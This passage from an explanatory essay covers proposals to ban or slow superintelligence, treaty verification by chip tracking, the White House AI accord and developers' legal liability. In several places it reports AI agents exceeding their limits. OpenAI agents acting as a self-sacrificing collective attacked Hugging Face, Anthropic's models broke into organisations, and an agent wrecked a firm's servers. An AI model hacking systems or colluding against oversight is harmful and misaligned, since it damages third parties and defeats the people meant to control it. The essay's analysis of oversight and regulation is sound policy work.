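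These skills also have good uses. A model that finds security flaws so that a system's owners can repair them needs much the same ability as one that exploits them. The draft requires ministers to prescribe precautions against improving the listed skills, and the precautions must also cover related abilities, such as programming, that could transfer to them. Ministers could block much useful software if they applied this strictly, but a loose approach might let developers carry on much as before.

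The ban on automated AI research is clearer, because it concerns what developers do rather than what their models may become. A company would commit an offence if it intentionally let AI systems do a substantial part of its research using methods that the systems chose and no human had approved before each important stage. Leaving an agent to design and run training experiments over a weekend could be an offence, even if the company's models were far from superintelligent. Supporters would argue that AI systems improving other AI systems are the most likely cause of a sudden jump in ability. Even so, life imprisonment seems excessive for running such experiments with a weak model.

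The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold by mid-2025. Most were plainly not superintelligences, so the pause would cover far more than its sponsors ultimately want to ban. But developers would know before starting a training run whether it was legal. Once the pause ended, the new department would have to replace the threshold with rules that were just as clear.

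### What one country can do alone

ControlAI's draft British bill covers only activities that take place in substantial part in the UK. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but a company could avoid the ban by moving its researchers and computers abroad. An American ban would have a much larger effect because most of the leading developers are in the United States, but it would still leave China free to continue.

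Miotti proposes a coalition of countries that would ban superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to stop others from building it. He doesn't want a global regulator. The coalition would start with bilateral agreements and use the West's control over advanced chips to check compliance. He argues that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces.

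That argument works on governments that accept that superintelligence can't be controlled. If the American and Chinese governments both believed that a superintelligence would escape its builder's control, neither would expect to gain by building one first, and each would mainly need reassurance that the other agreed. A government that expected to control the system would see a chance to dominate its rivals, and those rivals would have reason to race or to sabotage the system. Neither side can be sure what the other believes, so a promise alone would not be enough.

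Miotti's measures could deter a small country, but they might not stop China, which is developing its own advanced chips. Export controls give it another reason to develop them. The coalition might then have to choose between letting the project continue and threatening a nuclear-armed state. Using force against that state could itself cause a catastrophe.

Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quotes President Trump telling the United Nations on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI". Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Sobel wants the government to use that position to start international talks. ControlAI's draft would require ministers to seek a treaty and hold a high-level meeting on the subject at least twice a year, though they could do both without persuading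 anyone.

### Verifying a treaty by tracking chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Because they distrust each other, the treaty relies on limits that inspectors could check:

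| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Giving an existing model further training with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Training a model with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed if declared and monitored |
| Running a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in a facility open to monitoring |

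The main limit is one hundredth of the threshold at which California's safety law applies. The lower limit on further training is needed because a developer could improve an existing, very capable model without training a new one from scratch.

The rule on chips makes the other limits harder to evade. Running continuously at full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. Training usually runs well below full speed, so it would take even longer. Anyone who wanted to break the limit within a few months would need a much larger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

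Very large data centres are easy to find. Miotti cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But an image cannot show whether the chips inside are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to enter the building or attach monitoring equipment to the chips. They would also have to find chips that companies bought before the treaty began, which is harder than tracking new ones from a few factories.

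Better training methods would gradually weaken these limits. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about four and a half years. A hidden cluster of 160 H100s could then train it in two and a half months at full speed. The researchers' range was five to fourteen months per halving, so the drop to 10^24 could take between three and eight years.

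MIRI's draft treaty would allow the body running it to lower the limits, and would require member countries to ban research that makes training more efficient or easier to spread across hidden sites. Each reduction in the limits would affect more universities and small companies. The research ban would be harder to check than the limits on chips, because a better training method might fit on a few pages.

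US law provides a precedent for controlling dangerous knowledge. Since 1946, it has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody produces it. But most nuclear weapons designers worked for governments, while AI researchers work in companies and universities around the world and are used to publishing their results. A similar rule for AI would interfere with ordinary science much more, and in the United States it would face a free speech challenge.

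MIRI concedes that technical advances could make its treaty less effective and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. But a treaty that worked for only five or ten years could still be valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to control a superintelligence. Banning large training runs might also slow efficiency gains, since the benefits of some methods appear only at large scale.

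### What nuclear and biological treaties achieved

Miotti points out that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945, but that may be largely due to deterrence between nuclear-armed countries. A better comparison is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today.

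The treaty was only part of the reason, since many countries relied on American protection instead of building their own bombs. But it gave international inspectors something physical to track, because every nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Even so, Iraq, which belonged to the treaty, hid an enrichment programme that the inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

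The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is closer to the proposed bans in one way, because it prohibits a whole class of weapon for every member. It also shows how a treaty can define a ban without a numerical limit. It permits work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, and forbids quantities or types that have no such justification. But it created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit until 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

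Training the largest AI models currently resembles enriching uranium, since both need specialised equipment that few companies can make. If training keeps needing less computation, it will become more like biological research, where a small laboratory can do dangerous work and look like any other. A chip treaty would have the best chance of working if governments adopted it before then, which supports Miotti's sixth step.

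Neither treaty has been as reliable as his third step would require. The world has lived with North Korea's bomb for twenty years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty still restrains other countries. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, the ban could not fail even once. Supporters can answer that an imperfect ban would still reduce the number of attempts and delay the first success.

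A ban might also be easier to keep than a nuclear treaty, because a superintelligence that nobody can control wouldn't give its owner the power that a bomb does. President Richard Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because his advisers saw little military need for it when the country had nuclear weapons. But a government that expects to control a superintelligence has no comparable reason to give it up.

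## The autumn 2026 dispute over pacing AI and the White House accord

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies warned that they might lose control of their systems. By early December, people had cited that danger to argue for a coordinated slowdown, new laws and an outright ban. President Trump dismissed the danger, critics said it distracted from the companies' own decisions, and the companies signed a voluntary promise to check their systems.

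### From Amodei's essay to the December debate

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Sam Altman agreed the same day. He promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, wrote "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, while the technology investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

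Trump had rejected the idea by 14 September. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that he called the idea's premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six technology companies.

On 3 November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll doesn't show how many feared losing control of AI, since a voter may oppose a data centre because of electricity bills. Democrats also won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Those wins could matter sooner than the ones in Congress, because a state attorney general can sue a developer under existing law.

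Later in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He warned that humanity might lose control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. In early December Congress was discussing federal safety standards, independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports, but members had not agreed on whether to override state laws or who should write the new laws. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their committees' powers.

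Public opinion favoured some kind of restraint. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", according to CityNews. AP-NORC usually questions a little over 1,000 adults from a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the majority. But people can think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs, and their answer doesn't show which law they would support.

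### Amodei's case for slowing down together

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

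He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from such weak models. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers have real failures to study. He believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it well. He doesn't propose to halt training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
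2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second step is legally difficult because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise to improve products more slowly resembles a promise to produce less. Arguing that the agreement is for safety may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court replied that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for the public.

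Amodei therefore wants government support for some kinds of coordination. Altman said companies do not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. He is right about evaluators, since any company can admit them without consulting its rivals, but an agreement between companies to limit the pace of development would carry much more antitrust risk. Senator Hawley, whose bill would make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents, opposes an antitrust exemption.

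Other writers dispute that AI is about to improve itself rapidly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the arguments. The technologist Ramez Naam points out that AI can still automate only short research tasks, and that each further gain takes more computing power and money. METR, by contrast, guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic, though outsiders cannot check the data. If Naam is right, Amodei's 6 to 12 months may be too short. Amodei's second reason would still hold, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to build better versions of themselves first.

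### The argument that China would take the lead

Trump's main objection was that a slowdown would give China an advantage. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins".

This argument has some basis in fact. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* puts China's best models only months behind America's, and most are open-weight. If American companies held back their models for long, customers could turn to Chinese ones that no American regulator had checked. The article estimates that China's shortage of chips and American efforts to stop rivals from training on the outputs of American models would give the United States a year at most. It therefore rejects a permanent block on the most capable American models but favours a period of evaluation followed by gradual release.

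Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would not end the United States' lead, but he wants an extra year or two, which is hard to reconcile with Mint's estimate. Chinese companies would also slow down insofar as they depend on copying American models, but probably not by enough. His plan therefore needs either the agreement with China that he puts last or stricter controls on chips.

Trump's own chip policy weakens his argument. In December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. But if the lead over China matters so much that American companies must not slow down, it is odd to approve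 the sale of equipment China needs to catch up.

The argument also assumes that whoever wins the race will control what they have built. Trump can answer that he doesn't believe the AI would be uncontrollable, but then he is disagreeing with Amodei about the danger, and China's progress cannot settle that.

The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Both governments thus had reason to tell their publics that a slowdown would help the other side, which makes an agreement harder to reach. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, told critics that China is also worried about the danger and that it is too early to give up on diplomacy.

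### Wolf's case for trying anyway

Martin Wolf, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, concluded in a June column that *The Irish Times* reprinted that AI is definitely dangerous and that governments should certainly try to regulate it, but that they will probably fail because of this rivalry.

Wolf relies on the historian Niall Ferguson, who describes two arms races, one among a few companies and the other between the United States and China. Washington leaves its companies alone largely because it fears falling behind China. On this view, the companies will keep racing until the two governments reach an agreement, so Wolf proposes a disarmament treaty for AI. His one source of hope is that people are frightened enough to demand regulation.

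Other Irish Times articles took a similar position. In June, *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026) called for a global agreement. After Amodei's essay, *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) supported a slowdown but accepted that it would be hard "both practically and politically".

A rule that will probably fail could still justify considerable expense if it has a one-in-five chance of preventing a catastrophe. People often pay for protection that may not work. Wolf's position is weaker if failed regulation does harm, for instance by slowing only the careful companies.

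His pessimism is also too general. A treaty needs China's consent, but an American court can make OpenAI pay for a break-in whatever China does, and Illinois can send auditors into a developer's offices. Such measures would not stop a Chinese laboratory from building a superintelligence, but they could prevent some accidents by American companies. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* disputes the argument that rivalry would make even a pause fail because neither country would dare to maintain it.

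### Critics who blame the companies

Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, rejects the idea of a machine that nobody can control. She said there was no risk that superintelligence was coming. "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists," she wrote in a post that Common Dreams quotes. People who share her concern worry about governments and companies using AI for surveillance and manipulation, which they can do with existing systems.

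The July attack gives such critics a good example. Amodei describes OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group, and he warns against dismissing the attack as one company's failure. Yet OpenAI's staff had seen an alert in June and let the test continue. Dwelling on the agents' devotion makes the attack sound like a rebellion, when managers could have prevented it by cancelling the test.

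Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, makes a milder complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions come first, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has not delayed the sale. He also argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because it already does much of the testing that the government would require of its rivals.

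Even if Karpf is right about the motive, the warning may still be true. People who do not run AI companies give similar warnings, and some use them to make the companies more accountable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the companies themselves admit there is a good chance human life will end if they succeed, and compared this to "playing Russian roulette". A person who chooses to play is responsible for the result, even though nobody can control where the bullet is.

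Talk of losing control obscures who is responsible when the speaker treats building the system as inevitable. Wang avoided that mistake in his post by questioning whether superintelligence has to come and asking the industry to take "meaningfully different actions". But Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang did not say Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wants to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China to make the halt international.

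### What the White House accord promises

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the company's signatory, although CityNews names Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, had backed independent auditors two weeks earlier and attended the meeting, but neither he nor Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, signed.

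The text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, including four promises:

1. The company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
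2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

None of these promises limits how fast a company may improve its models, though that pace was the main concern of Amodei's essay. The accord includes outside evaluation, but not the continuous access that he and Altman had promised.

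On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord therefore covers the models that companies already build, despite its title. The new term could also cause confusion about the bills to ban superintelligence, because companies already sell what the White House now calls by that name.

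Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditors. Business Standard notes that there is no common auditor and no single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump welcomed this arrangement, saying "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. He was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would work.

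The events of June show that this might achieve little. OpenAI's own staff investigated the alert, much as an internal team would under the accord, and reached the wrong conclusion. An auditor arriving months later would have found the mistake only after the attack. Amodei's version is better because evaluators working in the building might have heard about the alert in time.

Karpf doubts that even his version would work. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the company staff around them would soon apply to join them, while evaluators on similar pay would depend on the industry's money. He compares the plan to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. He adds that banks tolerate resident supervisors because the government requires them to and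 can impose heavy fines.

The Enron comparison supports a slightly different conclusion from Karpf's. US law already required Enron to have an independent auditor, but this was not enough, because its auditor, Andersen, was also earning millions of dollars from Enron as a consultant. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. An AI law that merely made the accord compulsory would repeat the mistake of requiring audits without doing enough to keep the auditors independent. Outside evaluators can still be useful without a law. METR and Redwood Research corrected OpenAI's first account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had set the terms of their visit.

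Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but no court can enforce it and it sets no penalty for breaking it. Other laws might penalize a breach. A company that publicly promises an independent audit and never arranges it may be deceiving consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the commission, who says the commission could do much more to hold the industry liable for harm. State attorneys general could bring similar cases under their own laws.

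The promised board committee might also expose directors to shareholder lawsuits, since directors would find it harder to plead ignorance of a danger if the committee had received an auditor's report on it. A victim suing for negligence could cite the four promises as evidence of what the industry regards as reasonable care.

The accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In December Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Congress should not wait. After questioning Jensen Huang, who had signed the accord for Nvidia, about the risk of advanced chips reaching China, she said his conduct showed why he could not be trusted to regulate himself.

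### Public warnings as evidence in court

Executives who warn about their own products may be helping future plaintiffs. The US federal rules of evidence let a plaintiff use a company's statements against it, including what its chief executive says about its business. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect such warnings to help a plaintiff prove that the harm was foreseeable, and Florida already cites one against OpenAI. *Acting with AI* is more sceptical, because a developer that expects mistakes in general may not foresee the specific mistake that caused the harm.

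A warning's usefulness in court depends largely on how specific it is. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, which is almost no help in judging a particular accident. His September essay is far more useful to a plaintiff. If a swarm of Anthropic's agents built a botnet in 2027, the victims' lawyers could read his prediction to the jury. They could also quote his view that every leading company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. That view might hurt Anthropic more than the prediction, because it comes close to describing reasonable care.

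Altman and Musk may have made the essay usable against their own companies. The federal rules of evidence let a plaintiff use another person's statement against a defendant that has shown it believes the statement is true. "Dario is right" is arguably that kind of endorsement. Musk's lawyers would say he agreed with the general idea, not every sentence, and a judge might well accept that.

The essay appeared two months after the July attack, so it cannot show that OpenAI foresaw the attack. Hugging Face also could not use OpenAI's later precautions, such as admitting outside evaluators, to prove that OpenAI had been careless. The federal rules bar the use of improvements made after an accident to prove carelessness, so that companies don't put off repairs for fear that the repairs will be used against them in court.

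Foreseeing a danger is also different from being careless about it, so a developer that predicted an attack and took every sensible precaution could still win. Public warnings damage a defendant most where the plaintiff has to prove recklessness, for instance to win punitive damages. They help LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI, much less, because it has to prove knowledge.

A warning can reduce what the company owes a customer who read about an agent's dangers and used it anyway, because a court can find that the customer accepted the risk. The warehouse firm in the earlier example accepted no such risk, since it had no dealings with the agent's developer before the agent wrecked its servers.

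Lawyers may respond by advising executives to say less, which would leave the public worse informed. But a company that sells shares can also be sued for saying too little. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over reports that presented a security failure as only a possibility after Google had discovered one. Anthropic's models have already broken into three organisations. If Anthropic's share prospectus said only that its models might do this, investors could bring the same kind of claim.
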